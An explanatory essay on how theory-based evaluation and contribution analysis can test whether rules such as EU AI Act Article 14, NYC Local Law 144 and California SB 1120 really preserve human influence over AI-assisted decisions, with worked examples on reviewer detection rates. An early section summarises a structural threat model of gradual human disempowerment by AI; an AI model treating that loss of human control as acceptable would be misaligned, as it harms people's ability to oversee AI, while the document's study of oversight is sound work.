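# Theory-based evaluation and contribution analysis of rules meant to preserve human influence over AI

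## Why is it hard to know whether a rule keeps people in control of AI?

In theory-based evaluation, an evaluator judges whether a policy works by writing down the steps by which it should produce its result, then checking each step against evidence. Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, adapts this method to cases where many causes affect the same result and nobody can isolate the policy's own effect. Evaluators have mostly used both on public programmes, such as campaigns against smoking. Governments have since begun to adopt rules meant to keep people in charge of decisions that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or help to make, and these rules are hard to evaluate for much the same reasons. For example, a regulator can usually find out whether a firm has appointed a human reviewer, but will find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer changes any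 decisions.

It is hard to know whether a rule keeps people in control of AI because people can have formal authority but little influence over decisions. Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide. Human influence is the extent to which what people want or judge changes the resulting decisions. For example, an official who signs every recommendation that software gives her has full authority but almost no influence.

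### How people could keep authority and lose influence

Structural risks from advanced AI arise from incentives and from the way institutions depend on one another. They don't require a person who misuses a system or a system that pursues its own aims, the two concerns behind much of the worry about advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes one structural risk in detail.

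Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present, which Kulveit and colleagues attribute partly to people steering them deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. They think it may matter more that these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, so the American economy largely consists of people producing things for other people. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and listen to them, and its soldiers and police can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states" as a present-day example of what happens when the dependence weakens.

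AI could end institutions' dependence on people altogether. If AI systems do most of the work, income stops flowing mainly to workers, tax revenue comes from AI profits, and an automated security force has no conscience to appeal to. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike by replaceable workers costs an employer little. Where markets or governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than human staff did. Problems in one system also spread to others, because firms can spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising. Even a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. A state that supports its citizens with AI-generated wealth solves their income problem but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. In the extreme case, people can neither command resources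 nor affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be irreversible and class it as an existential catastrophe.

People can gradually lose control even if every AI system follows its instructions and none deceives anyone or malfunctions, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to a competitor that gives it up, and states face similar pressure from rival states. The outward forms of control may well survive this. The paper describes a state that runs on AI, where politicians still make the laws but rely on AI systems for advice on what to pass, for drafting and for explanations of existing law. Oversight boards still exist but struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. Checking only whether people keep their legal powers would therefore miss the loss of control.

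Kulveit and colleagues argue about where incentives lead, but they do not measure how much influence people have lost so far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops they describe only ever make matters worse, and that they leave out the resistance, conflict and correction that have accompanied earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that pressure in each system spills into the others and makes coordination harder, which is a reason for worry but does not establish how strong the resistance would be. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the writers say they are very uncertain how likely such scenarios are and unsure which interventions would help. An evaluator of rules can leave much of this dispute open. Even if Jedlička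 is right that societies correct their course, they do so partly through laws, so it still matters which laws work.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four lines of work. The first is to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. The second is to limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI autonomy in particular fields and AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue progressively. The third is to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The fourth is basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving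 human interests. They write that nobody yet has a compelling picture of how it could.

They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading or breaking the law and handing authority to AI anyway. A legislature therefore cannot assume that such a law will work. The paper lists "How can we measure the effectiveness of various intervention strategies?" among its research priorities but does not answer it.

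### Three kinds of rule

One existing type of rule that roughly fits this description is an oversight duty, which requires that a person be able to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains one for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes remote biometric identification. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it. These are all abilities, and a reviewer who has every one of them may still agree with the system every time, either because it is right or because she has stopped checking.

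A disclosure rule requires someone to reveal the use, testing or properties of an AI system. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers screen candidates for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require the employer to act on the audit's findings, so an employer can comply without changing how it hires, although separate laws against discrimination still apply.

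With a delegation limit, lawmakers reserve certain decisions for people, or allow an AI system to make them only under stated conditions. California's Senate Bill 1120 governs how health insurers decide whether to pay for treatment that a doctor has requested. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and that only a licensed physician or another licensed and competent professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Insurers may still use software in the review, provided that it does not "supplant" the professional's decision, according to the statute's text in AGORA's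 *California SB 1120* (2024). A physician who signs whatever the software suggests would seem to satisfy the requirement that a physician decide. But her signature does not show what she saw on her screen or how she reached her decision, so it cannot establish whether the software supplanted her judgement.

### Outputs, outcomes and the missing comparison

Evaluators distinguish a policy's outputs from its outcomes. Outputs are the direct products of carrying out the policy, such as an audit report, a notice to applicants, a stop button or a physician on the payroll. Outcomes are the changes that follow from those outputs. For the rules above, the outcome of interest is that people's judgement affects decisions.

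To say that a rule caused an outcome, one needs some idea of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe it directly. Suppose, with invented figures, that physicians at an insurer catch 20 of every 100 wrongful denials that its software recommends in the year before a rule takes effect, and 30 in the year after. The rise is ten. If an update had meanwhile made the software display its reasons, the physicians might have caught 28 without any rule, and the rule's effect would be two. If the software's remaining mistakes had instead become subtler, the physicians might have caught only ten, and the effect would be twenty. In general:

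before-and-after difference = effect of the rule + change that would have happened anyway

The comparison gives the left-hand side and nothing else.

ERA-LEARN's *Glossary*, which adapts terms from the OECD, defines attribution as the ascription of a causal link between observed changes and a specific intervention. Evaluators often want attribution in a stricter sense, which means showing how much of an outcome is due to one intervention. The standard way to do this is an experiment that gives the intervention to one group and withholds it from a similar one, to estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). A claim of contribution is weaker, because it holds only that the intervention was one of several causes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation*, a guide for Canadian federal evaluators, illustrates the difference with an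 allowance to draw nurses to rural areas. Whether nurses move also depends on the job market, the particular places and the nurses' backgrounds, so the evaluator asks whether the allowance made a noticeable contribution, and how.

Comparison groups for AI rules are hard to find. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the European oversight duty will cover all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI under Annex I, which concerns regulated products, from 2 August 2028. Researchers could compare the two groups during the eight months in between, but the groups contain unlike things, such as hiring software and medical devices. Firms abroad also make a poor control group. The Act applies worldwide to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines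 Introduces New Rules*, and a provider that redesigns a product for Europe may well sell the same version elsewhere. California's rule looks more promising because other states can serve as a comparison, but an insurer that operates in several states may use a single review process for all of them, and the rule would then partly affect the comparison states too.

The technology also changes while a rule takes effect. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 14 will first apply more than three years later because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. A study of reviewers in 2024 may describe software that nobody runs in 2028. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) poses a standing question for any body that governs AI: does earlier evidence still apply once systems, populations and regulations have changed? The period before a rule applies is also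 an unreliable baseline. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research on companies, reports that anticipating regulation can change what organisations do. If firms start to adjust in 2026, a 2027 baseline will already include some of the rule's effect, so a before-and-after comparison will understate that effect.

The outcome itself also changes slowly and leaves few clear signs. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they worry about have no external reference point to measure against. They also expect that an economy could grow fast while people's influence over it shrinks, so that prosperity would hide the loss. Figures on AI adoption do not help much. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, points out that programmers would not necessarily have lost influence in a world where everyone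 writes code with AI.

Asking people can also mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that risked leading users to distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in its summary, *Disempowerment patterns*, that users tended to rate such exchanges favourably at the time but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. These findings concern individuals' chats and apply only loosely to a claims department or a ministry, but they suggest that a satisfaction survey taken too early could give a misleading result.

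### Why a count of compliant firms leaves the question open

Regulators often settle for measuring compliance because they can observe it. A count of compliant firms has some value, because a rule that few firms follow has had little chance to work. But compliance mostly concerns outputs. The review of industry research uses the term "symbolic compliance" to describe firms adopting committees, documents and review procedures that satisfy a regulator without materially changing what the firms do or the risks they create. Under Local Law 144, an employer can comply fully and honestly without changing how it hires.

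The count can also be wrong. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate.

Studying the legal text more closely does not show whether a rule keeps people in control of AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) provides a careful tool for judging a country's rules from public policy evidence, with separate questions on topics such as incident reporting, independent oversight and redress. It assesses a provision's legal force separately from its level of detail, and it calls for a new version of the assessment when a later rule changes the meaning of an earlier result. A high score would mean that a country had adopted specific and binding provisions, but someone would still have to find out what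 happened in the offices where those provisions apply.

A theory-based evaluation starts with an explicit account of how the rule should work, which evaluators call a theory of change, and checks each step. The Treasury Board guide criticises experiments for treating an intervention as a "black box", because even a successful experiment can show that a policy worked without showing why. For Article 14, an evaluator would ask whether the provider built a usable way to override the system, and whether the organisation running it gave the job of using the override to someone with enough time and competence. She would then ask whether that person noticed when the system was wrong and reversed the output, and whether the reversal stood or a manager under pressure to clear a backlog restored the original. She would also look for other explanations of any improvement, such as better software or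 the threat of a lawsuit. This approach seldom yields a figure for the size of the rule's effect, but it can show whether the rule plausibly made a difference and, if it made none, at which step it failed.

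## How does an evaluator tell a wrong theory from a rule that was never carried out?

A rule that makes no difference may have failed in either of two ways, and each calls for a different remedy. In an implementation failure, nobody carried out the rule as designed, so the theory behind it went untested. In a theory failure, people carried out the rule as designed, but a causal link its designers relied on did not hold.

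Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to recommend which benefit claims to refuse, and a new rule requires an officer to review every refusal. A year later, wrongful refusals are as common as before. If officers are skipping reviews, the agency can hire more officers or discipline those who skip them. If officers do every review but miss the errors, stricter enforcement will do little to reduce wrongful refusals. The count of wrongful refusals would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to examine the steps between the rule and the result.

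### Where the distinction came from

The American sociologist Edward Suchman argued in a 1967 book that a programme's success or failure bears on whether the theory behind it is true. He developed the point in a 1969 essay, which appears in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Readings in Evaluation Research*. In his account, a programme tries to change an intermediate cause, which should then produce the desired effect. He called it "program failure" when the activity does not change the intermediate cause, and "theory failure" when the cause changes but the effect does not follow. An obesity clinic would show program failure if its patients did not lose weight, and theory failure if they lost weight but heart disease did not decline.

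Suchman's "program failure" is broader than implementation failure as defined above. If the clinic's staff did everything in the plan and the patients stayed the same weight, Suchman would call it a program failure. Here it counts as a theory failure, because the staff carried out the design and the designers were wrong about what to expect of patients. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976) raised a similar objection in *Evaluation Research*, arguing that when a programme does not change the intermediate cause, evaluators have grounds to question its theory and should not simply call the result a program failure. This matters for rules about AI because an officer can do everything a rule requires and still not read the file as carefully as legislators intended.

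In a 1972 textbook, Carol Weiss urged evaluators to work from a programme's assumptions. For a while, she recalled in *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, nothing seemed to happen. Around 1980 Huey Chen and Peter Rossi named the approach "theory-driven evaluation". They wanted theories close to the problem. To evaluate a programme against indiscipline in schools, they thought it more useful to understand authority and peer pressure in schools than to adopt a general theory of delinquency. Weiss returned to the idea in a 1995 essay on anti-poverty programmes. *How Can Theory-Based Evaluation Make Greater Headway?* (Weiss 1997) listed the obstacles evaluators had met, including a habit of confusing the theory of how staff will deliver a programme with the theory of why it will work.

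### Building a theory of change

A theory of change begins with a results chain, which runs from activities through outputs to immediate, intermediate and ultimate outcomes. Under the benefits rule, the agency assigns and trains officers (activity), and the officers review each recommended refusal (output). They notice the wrong ones (immediate outcome) and reverse them (intermediate outcome), so claimants receive what the law entitles them to (ultimate outcome).

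The chain alone states what should happen without explaining why. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat therefore asks evaluators to add several things to each link:

- **Causal link assumptions** are events or conditions that must hold for one step to lead to the next. For a review to reveal an error, the file must contain the facts that show it, and the officer must have time to read them.
- **Risks** are outside influences that could break the link. A surge in claims might leave officers two minutes per file.
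- **External factors** are circumstances beyond the agency's control that affect the result. A court ruling might change who is entitled to the benefit, or the supplier might release better software.
- **Existing evidence** on any of these belongs in the theory too, because it shows which parts are already well supported.

Risks and external factors overlap, and it matters little which heading an item goes under, as long as the theory includes it.

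Few official documents state all their assumptions. White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, recommends starting with the project's papers, showing a draft of the theory to the project's managers, and then reading earlier evaluations and academic work to find causal links that have failed elsewhere. The next step is to consult field staff and the people affected. White evaluated aid projects, and suggests asking how an average villager would hear of a project and why she would get involved. Here, an evaluator would ask how an officer with forty files on her desk would learn of the new rule and what would make her follow it.

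People close to a programme may also disagree about what it does. White describes social funds, which paid for small projects that local communities were supposed to choose. Managers believed public bodies would learn good practice from the funds, while critics believed the funds weakened those bodies by taking their staff and bypassing their procedures. The evaluators tested both accounts. In the benefits case, an evaluator might test the rival theory that a software supplier takes less care once it knows an officer will check.

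The finished theory has two parts, and either can fail without the other. The implementation theory describes how staff will deliver the intervention. Here, the agency hires officers, trains them and sends them the files. The intervention theory explains why people will then respond as the designers hope. An officer might find errors because she fears blame for a wrongful refusal, knows local facts that the software lacks, or reads letters from the claimant that the software could not interpret. Evaluators call these causal processes mechanisms, and each would leave different evidence in the agency's records. If fear of blame matters most, the records should show that officers check most carefully when claimants seem likely to appeal.

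*Theory-Based Evaluation*, a look back at Weiss's work ten years on, illustrates mechanisms with closed-circuit television in car parks. Cameras might reduce theft because police use them to catch and remove thieves, or because thieves see them and stay away. An unwatched camera could still deter thieves, but it would not help police catch them in the act. An evaluator who knows only that the cameras work cannot say whether the next car park needs someone to watch the screens. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* considers a programme that staff deliver correctly and that works, but through a mechanism its designers did not expect. The implementation theory is right but the account of why the programme works is wrong, so anyone who copies it may drop the part that mattered.

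### Which links to test

Even a modest programme depends on more steps than an evaluator has the resources to study. Weiss's 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* takes job training for disadvantaged young people as an example. The sponsors assume that these young people lack jobs because they lack skills and work habits. Weiss breaks the theory into fifteen small steps. Young people must hear of the training, sign up, attend and learn. Employers must have suitable jobs and offer them to the trainees, who must then stay in them. She reports that the best such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. The number of steps helps to explain why the figure is so low. If each of the fifteen steps held for 90% of the people who reached it, only about 21% would complete them all.

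Weiss advises evaluators to concentrate on assumptions that are central to the programme and still in doubt. They can treat well-established assumptions as fact. For the benefits rule, an evaluator can check the regulations to see whether officers have the power to reverse a refusal. It is much less certain that officers notice errors when most of the recommendations they see are correct. The rule achieves little if they don't, so the evaluator should test that assumption first.

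A programme's designers sometimes disagree about why it should work. For such cases, *Which Links in Which Theories Shall We Evaluate?* (Weiss, 2000) recommends collecting data that bear on more than one theory. Some supporters of the benefits rule may have hoped that officers would catch the software's errors, and others that the prospect of review would push the supplier to reduce them. The evaluator could then track both how many errors officers catch and how many the software makes before review.

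An evaluator should expect to find something wrong with the theory. Birckmayer and Weiss examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the original theory was not completely right in any of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that an evaluator will more often correct part of a theory than confirm or reject all of it.

### What each result permits one to conclude

The evaluator's conclusion depends on whether the intervention was carried out and whether the expected outcome appeared, which gives four possible cases.

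| | Expected outcome appeared | Expected outcome did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff carried out the intervention as designed** | The result fits the theory. Other causes, or a different mechanism, may still explain it. | Probably a theory failure, if the measurements were sound, enough time had passed and nothing outside hid the effect. |
| **Staff did not carry it out as designed** | Something else probably produced the outcome, or the part that staff did carry out was enough. The full theory remains untested. | Implementation failure. The theory may be right or wrong. |

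Even when staff carried out the intervention and the outcome appeared, the outcome might have appeared anyway. White therefore insists that a theory-based evaluation include a credible comparison with what would have happened without the programme. The Treasury Board guide allows an evaluator to test each link and account for outside influences instead, as contribution analysis does.

A missing outcome can also mislead. White notes in the World Bank booklet *Impact Evaluation* that child mortality rose in several African countries because of HIV/AIDS, even though more children had vaccines and safe water. Someone who looked only at the trend might have concluded that vaccines did not work. An early study can also miss an effect. Projects to give marginalised groups more power often make matters worse before they make them better, so a study in the first year could find a failure that a study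 in the fifth year would not.

A World Bank project in Kenya illustrates implementation failure. The project was meant to pass new agricultural research to advisers, who would take it to farmers. According to White's 2009 paper, the research never reached the advisers, who went on recommending practices that most farmers had adopted long before. Crop yields did not respond. An evaluator can learn little from this result about whether the new research would have benefited farmers, because they did not receive it.

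Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a Florida county where thirty-three organisations helped set up a programme to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals. After two years, 72% of these patients had received services from a community agency, compared with 92% in a similar county with no coordinator. Only 36% had their first contact within a month, compared with 81%, and more of them returned to hospital (47% compared with 38.5%). Because patients in the coordinated county received less care and received it later, the study can't show what prompt, coordinated care would have achieved, although Chatterjee and colleagues read the results as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions. The study does count against the narrower assumption that setting up a coordinating body will bring patients more services.

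The example also shows that whether something was "carried out as designed" depends on how the evaluator defines the design. The county carried out the design if it was to set up a coordinating body, but not if it was to deliver coordinated care. An evaluator of an AI rule has to settle the same question in advance, for instance by deciding whether a review counts once an officer has opened the file or only once she has read it.

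Both failures can occur together. If officers skip most reviews and would not have noticed the errors anyway, the agency may see only the skipped reviews, spend a year enforcing the rule, and then find that little has changed. When officers have carried out some reviews, the evaluator can detect the problem earlier by looking only at those cases. If officers missed most errors there too, that is evidence against the theory, whatever the compliance rate. However, officers who comply without pressure may be more conscientious than the rest, in which case their results will make the theory look better than it is.

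### The Bangladesh nutrition project

The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which the World Bank financed from 1995 to 2002, suffered from both failures. Local women trained as nutrition promoters weighed children under two every month and recorded their weights on growth charts. Children who were severely underweight or growing too slowly received extra food, as did malnourished pregnant women. The designers expected most of the benefit to come from advice to mothers, because they believed poor feeding habits mattered at least as much as poverty. They modelled the project on one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that the Bank considered a success.

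The project's own monitoring data showed large falls in severe malnutrition, and the Bank decided to expand the scheme nationally before the evaluation was complete. But malnutrition was falling across the country, which White attributes to higher rice yields, rising incomes and cheaper rice. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), which White also wrote, compared project areas with similar areas elsewhere. By the end of the project the difference was 1.2% in moderate malnutrition and 0.2% in severe malnutrition, while the project had aimed for cuts of 25% and 40% respectively. White's 2009 paper summarises the result as no impact, while the 2005 assessment calls it significant but very small.

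To find out why, the evaluators checked each step in the chain. Attendance was high, with promoters weighing over 90% of children at least sometimes and 88% regularly. But more than a third of women whose children were receiving extra food had neither talked to a promoter about nutrition nor attended a meeting where anyone discussed it. About 70% of the children who qualified for the food did not receive any, and 16% of the children who received it did not qualify. When the evaluators gave ten promoters four sample growth charts to interpret, none correctly identified the chart that showed adequate growth.

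The failures described so far are mostly in implementation, and better training might have fixed them. But the admission criteria included children whose growth had slowed even if their weight was normal, so a promoter who read every chart perfectly would still have fed many well-nourished children. Over 40% of the enrolled children were not malnourished.

Advice raised women's knowledge but much less often changed their behaviour. Living in a project area raised a woman's chance of knowing a given fact about nutrition by 7%, and full participation raised it by 10% to 23%. In project areas, 94% of women said they knew to avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% avoided it. Many could not afford to stop working. Women gained little from the extra food if they shared it with others (32% said they did) or ate it in place of a normal meal.

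The designers had also chosen the wrong people to teach, or at least too few of them. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and women who lived with their mothers-in-law often had to defer to them at home. One group of women told the investigators that they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. The Bank's appraisal document mentioned mothers 35 times, and husbands and mothers-in-law once each. White's team learned of the mother-in-law's role from anthropological studies, then used the survey's household lists to identify women who lived with their mothers-in-law. In more conservative areas, these women took part significantly less.

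The project also assumed that it could prevent low birth weight by increasing the weight that women gained during pregnancy. But a woman's weight before pregnancy matters more, so even meeting the target would have had only a small effect.

In his booklet, White divides these problems into "missing links", where the design left out something important, and "weak links", which result from poor implementation. He counts the gap between knowledge and practice as a weak link. Under the definitions used here it looks more like a theory failure, because mothers who received the advice and learned from it still did not, or could not, act on it. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since more lessons for mothers would not have persuaded their mothers-in-law, but inviting mothers-in-law to the lessons, as White recommends, might have. The national project went ahead on the same model and,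 according to White, was failing three years later and closed early.

### For whom, and where?

The Bank's 1994 study of the Tamil Nadu project had credited it with most of an unprecedented fall in malnutrition, although White later pointed out that no study of it met modern standards of rigour. If the model did work there, its disappointing results in Bangladesh need an explanation. Realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed in the 1990s, begins from differences of this kind. It asks what works, for whom and in what circumstances. Its proponents write the idea as

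outcome = mechanism + context

The plus sign is not arithmetic. It means that a mechanism produces a result only where conditions allow it to operate.

A realist evaluator writes several small theories and tests each one. The Treasury Board guide describes a midwife-led campaign against smoking. Warnings about harm to an unborn child may work best with pregnant women who have no children yet. Young women who are not pregnant may care more about their own image, so the campaign would need a different message for them. The evaluator compares how each group responds to each message and revises the theories.

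Averages can hide this sort of difference in the benefits office. Suppose experienced officers do half the reviews and notice 70% of errors, while new recruits do the other half and notice 10%. The average detection rate is 40%. Hiring more recruits to clear a backlog would increase the number of reviews but lower that average. The right remedy might be to train recruits more or to send difficult cases to experienced officers.

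White notes that an evaluator who tests twenty arbitrary subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect one apparent effect by chance alone. The evaluator should choose the groups before collecting the data and have a reason for each. White also defends measuring the average effect, which interests realist evaluators less. A legislature deciding whether to keep a rule needs to know its overall effect as well as whom it helps most.

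### A worked example: 10,000 benefit refusals

An evaluator cannot multiply the percentages from Bangladesh, because they describe different groups (all children, eligible children and pregnant women). To calculate how many cases get through the whole chain, an evaluator must measure each step's rate among only the cases that reached that step. The benefits rule, with invented figures, illustrates this.

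The AI system recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. Officers are supposed to review them all, but they review only 60% of the wrong ones. They notice the error in 40% of the wrong cases they review, and reverse the refusal in 75% of the cases where they notice an error. Of these reversals, 90% stand, and managers overturn the rest. The number of errors corrected is

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 162

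| Step | Wrong cases reaching the step | Rate | Cases that continue | Errors corrected if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reviews the case | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 270 |
| Officer notices the error | 600 | 40% | 240 | 405 |
| Officer reverses the refusal | 240 | 75% | 180 | 216 |
| Reversal stands | 180 | 90% | 162 | 180 |

The skipped reviews are an implementation failure. The low detection rate is a theory failure, because in those cases officers carried out the review and the expected result did not follow. Doubling the detection rate to 80%, with no improvement in compliance, would raise the number of corrected errors from 162 to 324. Full compliance alone would raise it to 270, leaving 730 people with wrongful refusals. An inspector would naturally start with compliance, though, because more errors drop out at the review step than at any other, with 400 cases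 going unread.

Improving detection would help more than increasing review, because an error that an officer notices has a 67.5% chance of being corrected for good (0.75 × 0.90). Reviewing a case that would otherwise go unreviewed gives it only a 27% chance, since the officer may still miss the error. An evaluator who ranks the steps by how many cases are lost at each would therefore recommend more review, the less effective remedy.

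Each rate applies only to cases that passed the step before. The officers notice 24% of all errors (240 of 1,000), but 40% of the errors they review. An evaluator who used 24% alongside the 60% review rate would count the skipped reviews twice and arrive at 97 corrections. The agency's log may show the share of all refusals that officers reviewed, but the share of wrong refusals they reviewed could be higher if they pick out cases that look odd.

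The rates may also affect one another. The figure of 270 depends on officers still noticing 40% of errors after taking on all the extra reviews. If the same staff had to hurry and detection fell to 24%, full compliance would correct 162 errors, the same number as before, even though the compliance figures would show complete success.

The calculation leaves out the 9,000 correct refusals. Officers will reverse some of these by mistake and award benefits to people who do not qualify. Suppose they also review 60% of these refusals and wrongly reverse 5% of the ones they review, and 90% of those reversals stand. That adds 243 errors while the review corrects 162, so the total number of wrong decisions rises from 1,000 to 1,081. At these rates of review and of reversals standing, the review adds more errors than it removes once officers wrongly reverse more than about 3.3% of the correct refusals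 they read. If better detection comes from training that makes officers more suspicious, the 324 corrections it produces might come with more wrongful awards.

A simple count of errors gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and many people would not. A wrongful refusal may leave a family without money for rent, while a wrongful award costs the state a payment it may be able to recover. A legislature could reasonably accept 243 wrongful awards to prevent 162 wrongful refusals, but it needs both figures to make that choice.

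## How can a rule's contribution be shown when its effect cannot be isolated?

An evaluator can measure every step of a review process and still not know whether the rule behind it made a difference, because other things may have changed at the same time. Suppose wrongful refusals at the benefits agency fall from 1,000 to 700 in the year after officers start reviewing refusals. During that year, the software supplier releases an update and a legal charity begins to help claimants appeal. The agency applies the rule to every case at once, so there is no comparison group.

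In a contribution analysis, the evaluator asks only whether the rule was one of the causes of the fall, then builds an argument from evidence and looks for its weak points.

### From performance reports to evaluation

John Mayne developed the method while working with Canada's federal auditor-general, according to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*. When a department publishes a performance indicator, readers tend to assume that its programme caused whatever the indicator shows. Mayne wanted departments to support that assumption with evidence or drop it. In a 1999 paper, he proposed building a "performance story" mainly from monitoring data that departments already had. He set out the steps for managers, researchers and policymakers in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001).

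Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire point out in *Contribution Analysis Applied* (2011) that Mayne at first accepted experiments as the best way to settle attribution. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026), Nielsen and Lemire trace his later scepticism to his papers of 2008 and 2011, which presented contribution analysis as a way to evaluate complex programmes. By 2011 he was arguing that nobody can establish the counterfactual in a complex system, and that evaluators can validly infer causes in other ways. This was a much larger claim for the method. A manager writing an annual report may only need a sensible account of her data, but an evaluator who offers an alternative to experiments has to show that her causal conclusions deserve similar trust.

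### The six steps

Mayne's steps form a cycle, and evaluators often go round it more than once. In the benefits case they might run as follows.

1. Set out the causal question. The evaluator decides what exactly she is asking, how certain the answer must be and which other influences are likely to matter. She also judges whether an important contribution is plausible at all. If the agency had given all 10,000 refusals to one officer, that officer would have to review about 45 every working day, and the evaluator might reasonably stop here.

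2. Develop a theory of change and identify the risks to it. This produces a results chain with its assumptions, along with a note of which links people dispute.

3. Gather the existing evidence. The evaluator collects what is already known about the results, the links and the other influences. The agency has review logs and appeal records, and researchers may have studied similar reviewers elsewhere.

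4. Assemble the contribution story and assess it. The story is a written account of what probably happened and why, and the evaluator marks which of its links are strong and which are weak. The logs show that officers reversed 260 refusals, but nobody has checked how many of those refusals were wrong. The software update could also explain part of the fall.

5. Seek additional evidence. The new data should bear on the weak points. Experts re-examine a sample of the reversed refusals and find that most were indeed wrong. The evaluator runs the old and new versions of the software on the same past claims, and estimates that the update accounts for about 100 of the 300 fewer wrongful refusals.

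6. Revise and strengthen the story. The evaluator concludes that the rule was one of the causes of the fall, alongside better software and the charity's help. She cannot divide the remaining 200 between the officers and the charity, because officers read a file more closely when they know that the claimant has an adviser. If important links are still weak she returns to step 4, or to step 2 if the theory itself needs changing.

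In 2012, Wimbush and colleagues proposed adding a seventh step to contribution analysis, in which the organisation uses the findings to improve its work.

### When is the claim justified?

An evaluator may infer a contribution when four conditions hold. The theory of change must be plausible. People must have carried out the activities as the theory describes (fidelity). Evidence must confirm that the expected results occurred and that the key assumptions held. The evaluator must also have examined other influences and either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged their part. Dybdal and colleagues count five conditions in one passage because they list the disproof of alternative explanations separately.

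The fidelity condition rules out an implementation failure, and the evidence condition rules out a theory failure. Accounting for other influences keeps the evaluator from crediting the rule with a result that something else produced.

Mayne's 2011 work also distinguishes three levels of analysis, which Dybdal and colleagues summarise. In a minimalist analysis, the evaluator develops a theory of change, confirms that the programme delivered its outputs, and relies on the theory for the rest. This can be enough when earlier research has established the later links. If nurses have given children a well-tested vaccine, the evaluator doesn't need to prove again that it produces immunity. In an analysis of direct influence, the evaluator adds evidence that the immediate results occurred and that the programme helped to bring them about. In an analysis of indirect influence, the evaluator also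 measures some later outcomes and tests the assumptions linking the immediate results to them.

For the benefits rule, a minimalist analysis would establish that officers reviewed the refusals. It would support almost no conclusion about human influence, because that influence depends on whether reviewers notice errors, and no earlier research has settled this the way vaccine trials settled whether vaccines produce immunity. An analysis of direct influence would cover whether officers noticed errors and reversed them. Only an analysis of indirect influence would establish whether claimants received what the law entitles them to.

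### Causal packages

An evaluator who calls a rule "one of the causes" of a result needs to say what that phrase means. Mayne took his account from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes an imagined house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit, inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right place were together enough to cause the fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. But the short-circuit would not have been enough alone, and it was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one too. Mackie calls this kind of cause an INUS condition, meaning an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

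He also gives a formal definition. Let P be the result, A the suspected cause, X the other members of its package, and Y all the other packages that could produce P. Then A is an INUS condition of P if

(A and X) or Y is necessary and sufficient for P,

and neither A nor X is sufficient for P without the other.

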